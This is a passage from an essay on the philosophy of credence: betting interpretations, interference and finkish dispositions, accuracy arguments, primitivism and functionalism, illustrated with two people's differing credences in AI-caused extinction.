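Lewis improved his account by including what a person would do as well as what they actually do. Defenders of the betting interpretation can do the same. Most people have never bet on the weather, let alone on AI, so if credences were the rates of actual bets, hardly anyone would have any. More plausibly, a person's credence is the rate at which she would buy and sell a bet if she had the chance. In *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014) call this the dispositionalist version. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain stimulus, as a fragile glass tends to break when something strikes it. On this version, Ana could have a credence in doom even if nobody ever offered her a ticket on it.

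Offering someone a bet may change the opinion the bet is meant to reveal. Ramsey noticed this in 1926 and compared it to a problem with measuring an electric field. A physicist can find the field's strength by placing a charge in it and measuring the force on that charge. But the new charge also exerts a force on the charges that produce the field, and may rearrange them.

### Chameleons, wires and glasses

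In 1978 the philosopher Robert Shope described a general mistake of this kind, which he called the conditional fallacy. Someone commits it by defining a thing in terms of what would happen in a situation that would itself change that thing. Suikkanen illustrates it in *Contractualism and the conditional fallacy* with Mark Johnston's example of a shy chameleon. Suppose "red" means "would look red to normal observers in good light". A chameleon is green when nobody is watching, but blushes bright red whenever anyone looks at it. By this definition, the chameleon is red even while it is unobserved and green.

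C. B. Martin's best-known example, from 1994, is an electrical wire. One might define a live wire as a wire that would conduct a current if a conductor touched it. Martin imagined a dead wire attached to a machine, an "electro-fink", that makes the wire live whenever a conductor touches it, so the dead wire meets the definition. The machine can also run in reverse, cutting off a live wire at the moment of contact, so that the wire is live but would not conduct if touched. Lewis points out in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) that a fast circuit-breaker does much the same.

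Philosophers call a disposition finkish if testing for it would make it disappear, and masked if it would remain but something else would prevent the usual response. A glass packed in foam, for instance, is still fragile although it would survive a fall.

Lewis thought a more careful definition could deal with finks. He imagined a sorcerer who is fond of a fragile glass and will toughen it by magic the instant anything strikes it. The glass is exactly like the others from its production line, so Lewis counted it as fragile too. What matters, on his account, is some property of the glass itself, such as its molecular structure. The glass is disposed to break if, were something to strike it while it kept that property for long enough, the blow and the property would together cause it to break. (Lewis also required the property to be the whole of the glass's own contribution to the cause.)

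Hájek disagrees in *Minkish dispositions*. He accepts that the sorcerer's glass is fragile but denies that it is disposed to break when struck, since the sorcerer will prevent it from breaking. He therefore treats these as different properties. If he is right, a person might have a credence of 0.6 without being disposed to bet at that rate.

### How a bet interferes

Betting on an outcome can affect it. Someone may be fairly sure of falling asleep tonight, but if she had money on it she might lie awake trying. In *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, Rees describes a snooker player with a credence of 0.2 that he will pot a ball. He refuses to stake £1,000 at 4 to 1, the odds that match his credence, because he expects to play worse with so much at stake. Another player might play better under the pressure and accept shorter odds.

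A bet can also carry information. If a stable hand offers to sell a cheap ticket on a horse, the buyer may suspect that the horse is lame. She may suspect the same if she makes the offer and the stable hand accepts too eagerly.

Accepting a bet can be evidence about the proposition being bet on. Rabinowicz and Eriksson imagine someone who is confident that she is not a gambler, until she finds herself accepting a bet on it. Whether she should allow for this in advance depends on a dispute in decision theory. Under evidential decision theory, what an act would indicate matters, so she should hesitate. Under causal decision theory, only what an act would bring about matters, and she has no such reason to hesitate because accepting one bet would not make her a gambler. Rabinowicz and Eriksson therefore don't rely on this case. The stable hand's offer causes trouble on either theory, because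 the buyer learns of it before she decides.

The problem is worse when the bettor controls the outcome. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that someone deciding what to do will bet on an option, whatever the odds, if the gain is large enough to make that option the best one. Suppose a man values a trip to the cinema at £10 and an evening at home at £12. For £9 he can buy a ticket that pays £10 if he goes to the cinema. Buying it and going would be worth 10 + 1 = £11, so he stays at home and doesn't buy it. If the ticket instead costs £90 and pays £100, the price is still 90 percent of the prize, but buying it and going is worth 10 + 10 = £20, so he should do both.

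He would also sell the £100 ticket for £90, because he could stay at home and keep the money. He would both buy and sell it at £50 for the same reasons. The betting interpretation therefore implies that his credence that he will go to the cinema is both 0.9 and 0.5.

Spohn and Isaac Levi concluded that people have no use for probabilities of the options they are choosing between. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, took them to mean that having betting rates for these options would be incoherent. Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replied that showing incoherence needs extra assumptions, and that he and Spohn had claimed only that such probabilities play no useful role in deliberation.

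Even if the betting argument is right about present choices, it also rules out credences that people clearly have about later ones, such as what they will do next summer. Money can influence next summer's holiday as easily as tonight's outing. Rabinowicz and Eriksson consider avoiding this problem by imagining that the bettor will forget the bet before she has to act. That removes the influence, but it's odd to think that her present credence about her holiday depends on an imaginary loss of memory.

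### Forged money

When the offer of a bet is itself evidence, a person's betting rate still matches the credence she has by the time she bets. Bradley and Leitgeb, in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart* (2006), illustrate this with a fair coin and a bookmaker who offers a bet on heads only if the coin has landed tails. A woman who knows his habit will refuse the bet, because the offer has lowered her credence in heads almost to zero. Rabinowicz and Eriksson object that the bet was supposed to reveal her credence before the offer, which was 1/2. Their objection seems right, because the betting interpretation has to cover people who have not been offered a bet, which is most people most of the time.

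Bradley and Leitgeb then describe a case in which even the later credence differs from the betting rate. The woman knows that she will be offered a bet on heads however the coin lands, and that if it lands heads, someone will have secretly swapped her banknotes and the bookmaker's for perfect forgeries. She learns nothing about the coin from the offer, so her credence in heads remains 1/2. Yet she should not pay anything for the bet, because she will lose real money if the coin lands tails and win only worthless paper if it lands heads. A dollar ticket on extinction has the same defect, because the dollar would be worthless if the ticket won.

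Bradley and Leitgeb were mainly interested in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers wake Beauty once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget the first waking. Each time she wakes, she can buy a ticket that pays £30 if the coin landed heads. If she always buys at £x, she gains £(30 − x) on heads and loses £2x on tails. Heads and tails are equally likely, so she breaks even on average when 30 − x = 2x, which makes the price £10, a third of the prize. Some philosophers conclude that her credence in heads on waking should be 1/3. Bradley and Leitgeb reply that the price is low because she buys a second ticket only when both tickets lose, and that her credence may still be 1/2. Their reply shows that the price alone doesn't settle which credence is right, and philosophers still disagree about it.

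Rabinowicz and Eriksson give a less fanciful case, in which a bookmaker requires a customer to agree to a price before he reveals whether she will be buying or selling. She can't tell whether his information makes a win more or less likely, so her credence stays the same. But she suspects that he will take the better side, so she refuses even a price that exactly matches her credence.

### The credence that guides a bet

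Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, identify what most of these cases have in common. When someone decides whether to bet on A, what matters is not her credence in A but

P(A would be true if she bet on it | she has the chance to bet on it).

She should accept the bet if its price divided by its prize is at most this number. The number is guaranteed to equal her credence in A only if having the chance to bet is no evidence about A and betting would not affect whether A is true.

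Suppose a hotel guest thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a wedding party on the floor above. Her credence that she will sleep well is 0.3 if there is a party and 0.9 if there isn't, so overall it is

0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.84.

The night porter now offers to sell her a ticket that pays £10 if she sleeps well. She thinks he would make this offer on 90 percent of party nights and 10 percent of quiet ones. The probability of a party and an offer was 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the probability of a quiet night and an offer was 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The two are equal, so the offer raises her credence in a party to 0.5. Her credence that she will sleep well, if she doesn't bet, falls to

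0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.6.

She also expects that betting would keep her awake on a third of the nights when she would otherwise sleep well, so her credence that she would sleep well if she bet is 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4. She will pay at most £4 for the ticket, although a credence of 0.84 would suggest £8.40.

If the porter had instead offered to buy such a ticket from her, she might have concluded that there was no party. Her credence would have risen to 0.9, and she would have wanted at least £9 for it, assuming that selling wouldn't affect her sleep. So there is no price at which she would both buy and sell. On the betting interpretation she therefore has no credence, although she had one before the porter spoke. Rees suggests that bettors protect themselves by keeping a gap between their buying and selling prices, but then neither price need equal their credence.

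### Rescuing the hypothetical bet

On the measurement view, interference might only limit where bets work, as extreme cold limits where a mercury thermometer works. Rabinowicz and Eriksson think this limit is more serious than it seems, because a bookmaker with inside information could offer a bet on almost any proposition. This is less of a problem in a laboratory, where an experimenter can have a computer choose the bets at random and tell the participants so. These precautions may make bets a decent measure of many credences, but a definition of credence also has to cover the guest in the hotel.

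Her case looks like Martin's wire. A defender of the definition can say that she was disposed to pay £8.40 all along, and that the porter's offer removed this disposition. Rabinowicz and Eriksson find the idea attractive but doubt that it works, because finks should be exceptions. If offers of bets regularly destroy or mask the dispositions they should reveal, it is doubtful that the dispositions exist. Even if they do, they can't make credences observable, which was the reason for bringing in bets.

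Lewis's improved definition of dispositions doesn't recover the right number either. Suppose the guest received the offer but kept her original opinion about the party. Her credence that she would sleep well without a bet would still be 0.84. But she would also still expect a bet to keep her awake on a third of those nights, so she would pay only 0.84 × 2/3 = 0.56 of the prize, or £5.60. To get £8.40, we would also have to remove that expectation, but she already had it before the porter came, so we would be imagining a guest with different beliefs.

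Some defenders of betting definitions say that decision theory concerns idealized agents, not real people. But nobody can observe an idealized agent betting, so it's unclear why her credences should need to be defined in terms of bets.

Sebastian Enqvist suggested placing the bettor in another possible world. The bettor is a double of the guest, exactly like her up to now, who bets on how the guest will sleep in this world. The double's worries about the money can't keep the guest awake. Suikkanen describes a similar move in ethics, due to Michael Smith. A squash player who has just lost would hit his opponent if he went to shake her hand. A perfectly rational version of him could shake hands safely, so asking what that version would do in his place gives bad advice. Smith instead asks what the rational version would want the actual, bad-tempered player to do, which is to stay away.

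Enqvist's proposal deals with the effects of a bet, but Rabinowicz and Eriksson note that the double may still learn something from the offer. If the porter in her world knows about a party in this one, the double will lower her price. We could stipulate that a random machine makes the offer and that the double knows this. Their deeper objection is that people add such stipulations because they already understand what the guest's credence is and want the imaginary price to match it.

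### An imaginary bet on doom

Rees, drawing on Eriksson and Rabinowicz, lists bets that nobody could collect on, such as "I will not collect my winnings" and "the world will end before the end of the year". People buy such bets anyway. The bookmaker William Hill reportedly took £119 from customers betting that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would end the world. At the advertised odds of a million to one, a £10 stake would have won £10 million. Perhaps the customers wanted the betting slip as a joke, in which case the price is weak evidence of their credences.

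If we imagine Ana and a bookmaker surviving in a bunker so that they can settle a bet on extinction, humanity is not extinct, and the bet is on a different event. Survivors of permanent disempowerment might settle bets among themselves, but if human courts could still enforce large contracts against anyone who refused to pay, the disempowerment would hardly be severe.

The payer and the recipient need not be human. Suppose some aliens promise that if humanity dies out, they will spend Ana's winnings on protecting life elsewhere, and that she values this as much as having the money now. Ana's actual credence in extinction is 0.1, because she doesn't believe such aliens exist. But if she thinks they would prevent half of the extinctions that would otherwise happen, then in the hypothetical case she would pay only 5 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if humanity dies out.

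A better hypothetical bettor is a double of Ana who lives in a safe world, where a dollar keeps its value, and bets on extinction in Ana's world. A random machine offers her the ticket, and she knows that the offer is no evidence about whether the extinction will happen. She would pay 10 cents, while Ben's double would pay a tenth of a cent. The bet is still on the same event, and nobody in Ana's world has to survive for it to be settled.

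Defenders can strengthen this with Ramsey's own comparison. Test charges disturb electric fields, so physicists define a field's strength as the force per unit of charge on a charge too small to disturb anything. No real charge is that small, but the definition is still useful. Smaller stakes would likewise reduce some interference, since few people worry about losing a penny, and the imagined double removes the rest. It doesn't matter that nobody can carry out the experiment, because a glass in a sealed vault is fragile even if nobody can reach it to strike it.

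This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Ana and Ben's disagreement is empty because they would pay the same for a real ticket on extinction. It describes a situation in which their different opinions would lead to different prices. But it doesn't explain what those opinions are. The physicist can say what a small charge is without mentioning the field, whereas the double has to be someone whose credence in extinction is the same with or without the offer. Martin similarly warned that a definition of a disposition is circular if it has to hold the object's dispositions fixed.

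If someone calculated that Ana's double would pay only 5 cents, we would check whether the double had learned something from the offer or had begun to worry about her own world, rather than conclude that Ana's credence was 0.05. The price of 10 cents seems right only because we have already assumed that the double is as confident of extinction as Ana is. A defender could accept this circularity and define credences together with desires and other attitudes, as Lewis did. Betting would then no longer define a credence, but would be one of the many things it helps to explain, along with Ana's career and her campaigning.

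## Credence as an unanalysed concept (1998 to 2007)

If betting is only one of many things that a credence helps to explain, perhaps philosophers don't need to define credence by bets or preferences. They had been building a case for this view since the late 1990s. In 2007 Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek concluded that credence should be a primitive concept, one that a theory uses to explain other things without defining it.

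### Closeness to the truth

Philosophers have usually explained credences by their effects on action. Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, argues that this obscures the fact that credences also represent the world more or less accurately.

One of Joyce's targets is de Finetti's later method, in which a person names a number and pays a penalty equal to the square of its distance from the truth. De Finetti often wrote as if a credence were by definition the number a person would name. Joyce objects that we can always ask why the definition uses squares. If the penalty were the distance itself, a woman with credence 0.6 in rain would expect a penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 if she named 0.6, but only 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 if she named 1. She would name 1, and the definition would count her as certain of rain. Squares work better because they lead people to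 name their real credences, but that reason makes no sense if "credence" just means the number they name.

Joyce's account starts from Jeffrey's distinction between guesses and estimates. A guess that a baseball player will get two hits in his next ten turns at bat is equally wrong whether he gets three or ten. An estimate of two is much better if he gets three than if he gets ten. An estimate of 3.27 can also be sensible, even though the number of hits must be whole. Joyce holds that a credence is an estimate of a proposition's truth value, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false.

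This leads to an argument for probabilism that involves no bets. Suppose a man has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.2 in no rain, which add up to only 0.8. One measure of his inaccuracy is the Brier score, the average squared distance between his credences and the truth values.

| Credences in rain and no rain | Inaccuracy if it rains | Inaccuracy if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
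| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

The second pair is more accurate whether or not it rains. On a graph where each pair is a point, the truth is at (1, 0) if it rains and at (0, 1) if it doesn't, and pairs that add up to 1 lie on the straight line through those two points. The shortest route from the man's point to the line meets it at a right angle, at (0.7, 0.3). The man's point, (0.7, 0.3) and the truth form a right-angled triangle whose longest side runs from the man's point to the truth, so (0.7, 0.3) is closer to the truth in either case.

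Joyce proves a similar result for larger sets of propositions and for every measure of inaccuracy that meets six conditions. One condition is that moving a single credence closer to the truth always improves accuracy. This rules out judging people only by their calibration, for example by whether half of the claims they give 0.5 are true. Suppose two of four claims are true. Someone who gives all four 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, while someone who gives the true ones 1 and the false ones 0.1 and 0 is not, even though each of her credences is closer to the truth.

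Another condition is easier to doubt. If two different sets of credences are equally accurate, Joyce requires the set halfway between them to be more accurate than either. He reasons that if a change in someone's credences doesn't improve accuracy, repeating the change shouldn't improve it either. But that supports only a weaker condition, that the halfway set is at least as accurate. The average plain distance meets the weaker condition, and on that measure the man's credences score 0.3 if it rains and 0.7 if it doesn't. No other pair of credences scores better in both cases, because the two scores always add up to 1. The argument for probabilism therefore depends on excluding measures like this one. Philosophers have since looked for better conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* presents, after Joyce's conditions,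 a set that Leitgeb and Pettigrew proposed in 2010.

Joyce doesn't assume that real people have exact credences, and he applies the same reasoning to comparisons of confidence. The woman at the raffle broke Scott's condition, which some critics thought too technical to be a rule of rationality. On Joyce's account, any numbers that fit her comparisons are less accurate than some other set, whoever wins the raffle.

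Accuracy also applies to credences about extinction, which no betting ticket could express. If AI wipes out humanity in the next 100 years, Ana's credence of 0.1 will have missed the truth by 0.9 and Ben's credence of 0.001 by 0.999. If it doesn't, hers will have missed by 0.1 and his by 0.001. One of them will have been closer even if nobody survives to work out which. But a credence has to exist before anyone can score it, and Joyce doesn't explain what makes 0.1 Ana's estimate.

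### Fear, confidence and performance

Christensen (2001) points out in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* that credences affect much more than choices. An athlete may perform badly because he has little confidence of success. Someone who expects people to like her may make a better impression. A character in a film becomes more frightened as he grows more confident that a stranger is in his house. Patients often improve because they are confident that they are taking an effective medicine, so drug trials have to allow for the placebo effect. Credences also explain other credences, as when a meteorologist becomes more confident of rain after learning where the weather systems are.

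A man who would pay more for a bet that pays out if there is an intruder would also be more afraid. The obvious explanation is that a single state produces both his willingness to pay and his fear. If a credence were just a disposition to bet at certain rates, this connection would be a mystery. Decision theorists sometimes reply that they are interested only in belief as a basis for action. Christensen answers that people don't have separate opinions for making choices and for their emotional lives.

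These other effects can provide evidence where bets don't. The devastated surgeon would pay nothing for a ticket on his wife's death, but he lies awake worrying. Ana may worry about AI while Ben doesn't. But worry has the same problem as bets, because it depends on how bad people think an event would be as well as how likely they think it is.

Ana and Ben's inferences are better evidence of their credences. Suppose both think that Iceland's democracy has a 50 percent chance of lasting another 100 years if there is no AI catastrophe, and no chance if there is one. Ana, who gives a catastrophe a 10 percent chance, should have a credence of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 that the democracy will last. Ben, who gives a catastrophe a 0.1 percent chance, should have a credence of 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.4995. These figures don't depend on how much either of them cares about Iceland, though someone would still have to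 find out what they are.

Christensen also thinks that a being could have beliefs without any preferences. We can imagine gradually coming to care about nothing, and it doesn't seem that we would lose all our beliefs when we stopped caring about the last thing. Someone might reply that such a being would still form the right preferences if it began to care. But perhaps it can't begin to care, or perhaps the change would alter its beliefs, in which case the reply commits the conditional fallacy.

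Christensen allows that credence's links to preferences, emotions and other states may partly make it what it is, as functionalists think. He objects to defining credence by just one of these links, but he doesn't conclude that it is primitive.

### The team owner, the puritan and the monk

Eriksson and Hájek went further in their 2007 paper "What Are Degrees of Belief?", which examines the leading definitions in turn. One of their examples is a team owner who bets on his team out of loyalty. If he would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar on a win, the betting interpretation gives him a credence of 0.7 in victory, even if he privately expects to lose. Another example is a puritan who may have a firm opinion about who will win but has no betting rate because she never bets.

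These two cases are weak objections to theories based on preferences in general. The puritan will still carry an umbrella if she expects rain, and the owner may decline to book a hall for the victory party. Ramsey's traveller at the crossroads also reveals her credence without gambling.

Eriksson and Hájek's best-known example is aimed at these broader theories too. They imagine a Zen monk who has credences but no preferences. He looks across a valley, confident that the mountain on the other side is Everest and not K2. Savage's definition requires him to prefer one prize to another, and he doesn't. Ramsey's formula makes his credence 0/0, which is undefined, because every outcome has the same utility for him. Yet he seems to be more confident of Everest than of K2.

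It is doubtful whether a living monk could have no preferences, since someone who eats his rice, or even goes on sitting still, seems to prefer doing so. But Eriksson and Hájek need only a conceivable monk, because a definition of credence has to hold in any case we can coherently describe. Elliott replies that an account centred on preferences can allow for such a monk.

Their next argument concerns direction of fit. If a man believes that his kitchen is clean and it isn't, he should change his belief. If he wants it to be clean and it isn't, his desire isn't mistaken, and he has a reason to start cleaning. Beliefs should fit the world, while desires and preferences guide efforts to make the world fit them, so it would be strange if a credence were nothing but preferences. This argument is suggestive but not decisive, because some preferences do respond to evidence. Someone who prefers a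 ticket on rain to a ticket on sunshine should reconsider when the sky clears. A critic of the preference view can reply that she should do so only because her credence in rain ought to change, but that raises the question of whether credences explain preferences or preferences explain credences.

We normally say that a woman would pay 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains because her credence in rain is 0.3. If her credence were just her willingness to pay that price, we would be explaining her willingness by itself. Defenders of the betting view can reply that we also explain why a glass broke by saying it was fragile. But that explanation tells us little unless something about the glass made it fragile, and Eriksson and Hájek argue that credences and utilities underlie preferences.

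### What makes a good primitive

Definitions have to stop somewhere. Mathematicians, for instance, build set theory on membership without defining it. Eriksson and Hájek would leave a concept undefined only if people already grasp it to some extent, it resists analysis, and it helps to explain a good deal else. They think credence meets these standards because people understand what it is to be more confident of one thing than another, the proposed definitions fail, and theories of decision and evidence use credences to explain a lot.

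The failure of past definitions is fairly weak evidence that credence cannot be defined, since somebody may find a better definition. The concept's usefulness is a stronger reason to keep using it in the meantime. An undefined concept also doesn't have to stand for a mysterious state. People had the concept of water long before chemists discovered what water is made of. Similarly, Ana's brain may determine her credences even if no definition of "credence" mentions brains. Bets can still be evidence of credences, as the measurement view holds.

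### Credences as beliefs about probability

Someone could reject every definition of credence based on preferences and still analyse it in other terms. *Belief about Probability* (Buchanan and Dogramaci 2024) analyses a credence as an ordinary full belief about a probability. On this account, Ana fully believes that there is a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe, rather than believing to a low degree that there will be one.

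They draw support from the way people talk. When someone tells us that it will probably rain, the probability is part of what she tells us, not the degree to which she tells it. If we trust her, we believe the same thing, that it will probably rain. The account can also explain vague credences. A person can believe that rain is likely without believing that it has any exact probability, just as a novelist can make Sherlock Holmes tall without giving his height.

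The account also offers a simple explanation of probabilism. Someone with a higher credence in rain than in "rain or snow" believes two things about probabilities that can't both be true. This is irrational for the same reason as believing both that it will rain and that it won't.

Eriksson and Hájek reject reducing credences to beliefs about probability because no type of probability seems to fit. Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, illustrates the problem with Amy, who has credence 0.5 that her package has arrived. She knows that the physical chance is now 0 or 1, because the package either has arrived or hasn't. There is no obvious series of similar deliveries whose frequency she has in mind. If the probability is her own credence, the account is circular. The remaining candidate is evidential probability, the degree to which evidence supports a claim, which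 is what Buchanan and Dogramaci mean.

A variation on the example, which Lennertz takes from Konek, also poses a problem here. A reliable mathematician tells Amy that the package has arrived if and only if a certain mathematical claim is true. Her evidence settles whether the package has arrived, so she knows that the evidential probability is either 0 or 1. But she can't tell whether the mathematical claim is true, so a credence of about 0.5 seems reasonable. She has that credence without believing that the evidential probability is 0.5.

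Buchanan and Dogramaci reply to such cases by distinguishing what a belief is about from what its truth depends on. A child can believe it is noon without any beliefs about time zones, although the time zone affects whether she is right. Similarly, someone can believe that a chance is 50 percent without a belief about any body of evidence. They describe a meteorologist who knows that his data make rain either very likely or very unlikely, but also knows that a drug has impaired his ability to interpret them. His credence of 0.5 may be correct, since his total evidence includes the fact about the drug.

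This is less convincing for Amy. Buchanan and Dogramaci hold that evidential probabilities match the credences of an ideally rational thinker with the same evidence, and such a thinker would presumably know the mathematics. Lennertz suggests instead that Amy accepts a probability of 0.5 without believing it. Accepting something in this sense means letting it guide one's actions in a particular context without being committed to its truth. That could explain how she plans her day, but it less clearly explains her hopes and worries about the package, which don't seem to change with the context in the same way.

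Even a successful version might only replace one unanalysed concept with another, because Buchanan and Dogramaci leave open whether anyone can define evidential probability. They also assume that the same evidence never supports two different probabilities for the same claim, so if Ana and Ben have the same evidence, at most one of them is right. If that evidence fixes no exact probability of catastrophe, neither figure can be correct, though they would still have different beliefs.

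### What primitivism leaves open

Leaving credence undefined doesn't explain why it should come in numbers. *Measurement of Subjective Probability* asks what psychological reality the numbers correspond to, and what makes a difference between two numerical descriptions meaningful. Primitivists can say that confidence simply comes in degrees, but that isn't enough to justify numbers, since friendship also comes in degrees and nobody thinks one friendship is 3.7 times as close as another.

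An undefined quantity can still have a well-founded scale. Even if nobody could define mass, a balance would show that two equal lumps of iron together match a lump with twice the mass. Comparisons with draws from an urn of balls might give confidence a scale in the same way. Primitivists need such a scale to say that Ana is 100 times as confident of doom as Ben, and not just more confident.

Primitivists also need a reason why credences should obey the axioms of probability. They can't rely on Dutch book arguments alone, because on their view a person's betting prices may differ from her credences. Joyce's argument suits them better because it doesn't involve preferences. But it requires the distances between credences to be meaningful as well as their order, so it depends on an answer to the question about numbers.

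Learning other people's credences is harder still. Christensen suggests that credences may be like the unobserved entities in science, which researchers know through their effects. An observer could then learn about Ana's credence from her words, her worries and her inferences. But the observer must already know which effects go with which credences, and must have learned this from cases where the credences were known in some other way.

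Ana could start from her own case. In *Knowing Our Degrees of Belief*, Dogramaci (2016) argues that people can know their own credences by introspection, without detecting any special feeling or having a theory of what determines credences. If so, Ana can notice how she talks and acts when she is about 10 percent confident of something, and assume that other people are similar. This wouldn't help her much with the monk, who has no reason to say or do anything. She could only look at the mountain he is looking at and assume that he draws the same conclusion she does.

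According to primitivism, the difference between Ana and Ben is real. They have different credences, although they would pay the same for a ticket on extinction, and their credences could still differ if both became monks. But if Ben began to talk, campaign, worry and reason about AI exactly as Ana does, most people would conclude that he had come to share her credence. Primitivism doesn't explain why they would be right, or why his behaviour would be evidence of his credence at all.

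## Credence as a state with a causal role (2007 to the present)

Functionalism, unlike primitivism, can explain why Ben's behaviour would be evidence of his credence. On this view, an inner state is the credence it is because of its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. A valve is anything that lets a fluid through under some conditions and stops it under others, whether it is made of brass or heart muscle. Likewise, a brain state is a high credence in rain if things like dark clouds and forecasts tend to cause it and it makes people who want to stay dry take umbrellas.

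The role has to include desires because a credence doesn't lead to any particular action by itself. Someone who is confident of rain and wants her garden watered will leave the hose in the shed. Ramsey was already close to this view when he called a belief's degree a causal property of the belief. But much of the recent work responds to Eriksson and Hájek, who argued in 2007 that no definition of credence in terms of preferences could succeed.

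### Tracking the truth and guiding action

After showing how bets interfere with the beliefs they are meant to reveal, Rabinowicz and Eriksson end by sketching a functionalist alternative. They propose that beliefs are inner states that come in degrees and have two roles, tracking the truth and guiding behaviour. Together these roles fit a person's behaviour to the world so that she flourishes. They leave open whether flourishing means getting what she wants, living well by some objective standard of human nature, or leaving many offspring.

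Beliefs differ from desires in that they track the truth, and Rabinowicz and Eriksson suggest using something like the Brier score to measure how well credences do this. Human extinction has never happened and corrected anyone's credence in it, so for Ana, tracking the truth has to consist in how her state responds to evidence, such as the results of safety tests on AI systems.

The proposal also accounts for the hotel guest, who had credence 0.84 that she would sleep well but would pay the porter only £4 for a ticket worth £10 if she did. That credence may explain why she didn't ask for a quieter room, while a different credence, about how she would sleep if she bet, explains her price.

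Rabinowicz and Eriksson admit that this account is very simplified. Wishful thinking may help people flourish without tracking the truth, and confidence can improve a person's performance without guiding any choice. They expect a correct theory of creatures as complicated as people to be complicated too. That is reasonable, but it leaves much unexplained, such as how a credence of 0.1 guides behaviour differently from a credence of 0.001.

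### People who don't maximise expected utility

Expected utility theory could supply the missing detail. A credence of 0.1 would be the state that makes a person give an outcome a tenth of the weight she would give it if she were certain. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that real people don't weigh outcomes this way. They were criticising attempts to define credences by representation theorems such as Savage's, but their evidence is also a problem for any functionalist who takes the role of credence directly from expected utility theory.

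Many people would drive across town to save $10 on $50 of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. Experiments have found similar inconsistencies. Most people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80 percent chance of $4,000, yet prefer a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000. The second choice is the first with both chances divided by four, so anyone who maximises expected utility would choose the same prize both times. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported such violations of expected utility theory in 1979 and proposed a rival, prospect theory, to explain them.

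A defender of expected utility could say that the shopper enjoys a bargain on groceries more than a bargain on computers. Meacham and Weisberg reply that if utility includes every impulse and habit, it becomes whatever part of a preference belief doesn't explain, and any behaviour would then maximise it.

Meacham and Weisberg also consider two ways of weakening the claim. The first is that people's preferences come close to maximising expected utility. But prospect theory and other rivals fit those preferences better, and a rough match can't provide the exact definition the theorems were supposed to give. The second is that if someone's preferences did satisfy the conditions of a theorem, the theorem would identify her credences. Meacham and Weisberg answer that such people are too unlike us for anyone to know what would be going on in their heads. They compare the claim to saying that perfect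 utilitarians would have no bodily desires, which we have no evidence for or against. Even if the second claim were true, it wouldn't reveal the credences of real people, whose preferences break the conditions.

These objections are strong against definition by theorem but weaker against functionalism, because a functionalist can take the role of credence from whatever theory of choice psychologists end up with. Meacham and Weisberg favour a similar approach. They would treat credence as a theoretical notion that grew out of everyday talk of confidence, and leave psychologists to work out more exactly what it is and how it behaves.

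Elliott also leaves the final theory of choice open. He points out that nearly all the rivals to expected utility theory build on it and keep Ramsey's betting formula, or something close to it, as a special case. The general idea therefore survives, but with less precision. Prospect theory, for example, gives small probabilities more weight than expected utility theory does. If Ben treats a chance of 0.001 as though it were 0.005, an observer who relies on expected utility will overestimate his credence fivefold, though it will still look far lower than Ana's.

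### Two monks and a robot

Elliott mainly aims to defend the idea that the link between credences and preferences is especially important against Eriksson and Hájek's example of a monk who has credences but no preferences. He imagines two such monks, Zee and Zed. Suppose Zee has credence 0.9 that the mountain across the valley is Everest and Zed has credence 0.8. Neither prefers anything to anything else, so their preferences are identical and can't account for the difference.

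Elliott agrees that this refutes the view that a person's preferences at a given time always settle her credences at that time, but he doubts that many people ever held it. He also thinks the view would fail even if a person without preferences were impossible. On most theories of choice, even someone who prefers some things to others can have preferences that fit several sets of credences. Theorems like Savage's avoid this only by assuming that people have an enormously rich set of preferences, including preferences between options that nobody could offer them.

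Lewis's revised principle, which takes account of what people would do after learning new evidence, doesn't distinguish between the monks, because Zee and Zed would be indifferent between all their options whatever they learned. Lewis's principle of charity may not help either, since the monks could have lived similar lives and seen the same evidence. Elliott therefore suggests asking what each monk would prefer if his beliefs stayed the same and his desires changed.

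He explains the idea with a robot called Robo, whose designers built it to follow a theory of choice much like expected utility theory. Its casing is partly transparent, and inside its head are two compartments labelled "bel" and "des". Each has many possible settings, and the two settings together determine what Robo would choose. An observer could find out what the settings of the "bel" compartment represent as follows:

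1. Keep "bel" on one setting, work through every setting of "des", and record the preferences that Robo would have each time.
2. Do the same for every other setting of "bel". Each setting now has its own collection of possible preferences.
3. Take a credence function, meaning a complete assignment of credences to propositions. Use the theory of choice to work out every set of preferences it could produce when combined with some set of desires.
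4. Match the collections. If a setting of "bel" has the same collection as a credence function, Robo has those credences whenever "bel" is on that setting.

The match identifies the setting, regardless of the compartment's label. Robo may even have no preferences at the moment, because "des" happens to be on a setting that makes everything equally good. The setting of "bel" still has its collection, just as a key in a drawer still fits its lock.

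The method works only if no two credence functions have the same collection, and Elliott argues that none do. If two functions differ, they give different numbers to some proposition. Suppose one gives rain 0.3 and the other gives it 0.5. We can then choose desires on which a pear is worth 1, a turnip 0 and an apple 0.3. A robot with the first function will be indifferent between an apple and a bet that pays a pear if it rains and a turnip if it doesn't, because the bet is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. A robot with the second function will prefer the bet, which is worth 0.5 to it. The same test would distinguish Zee from Zed if they came to have desires like these.

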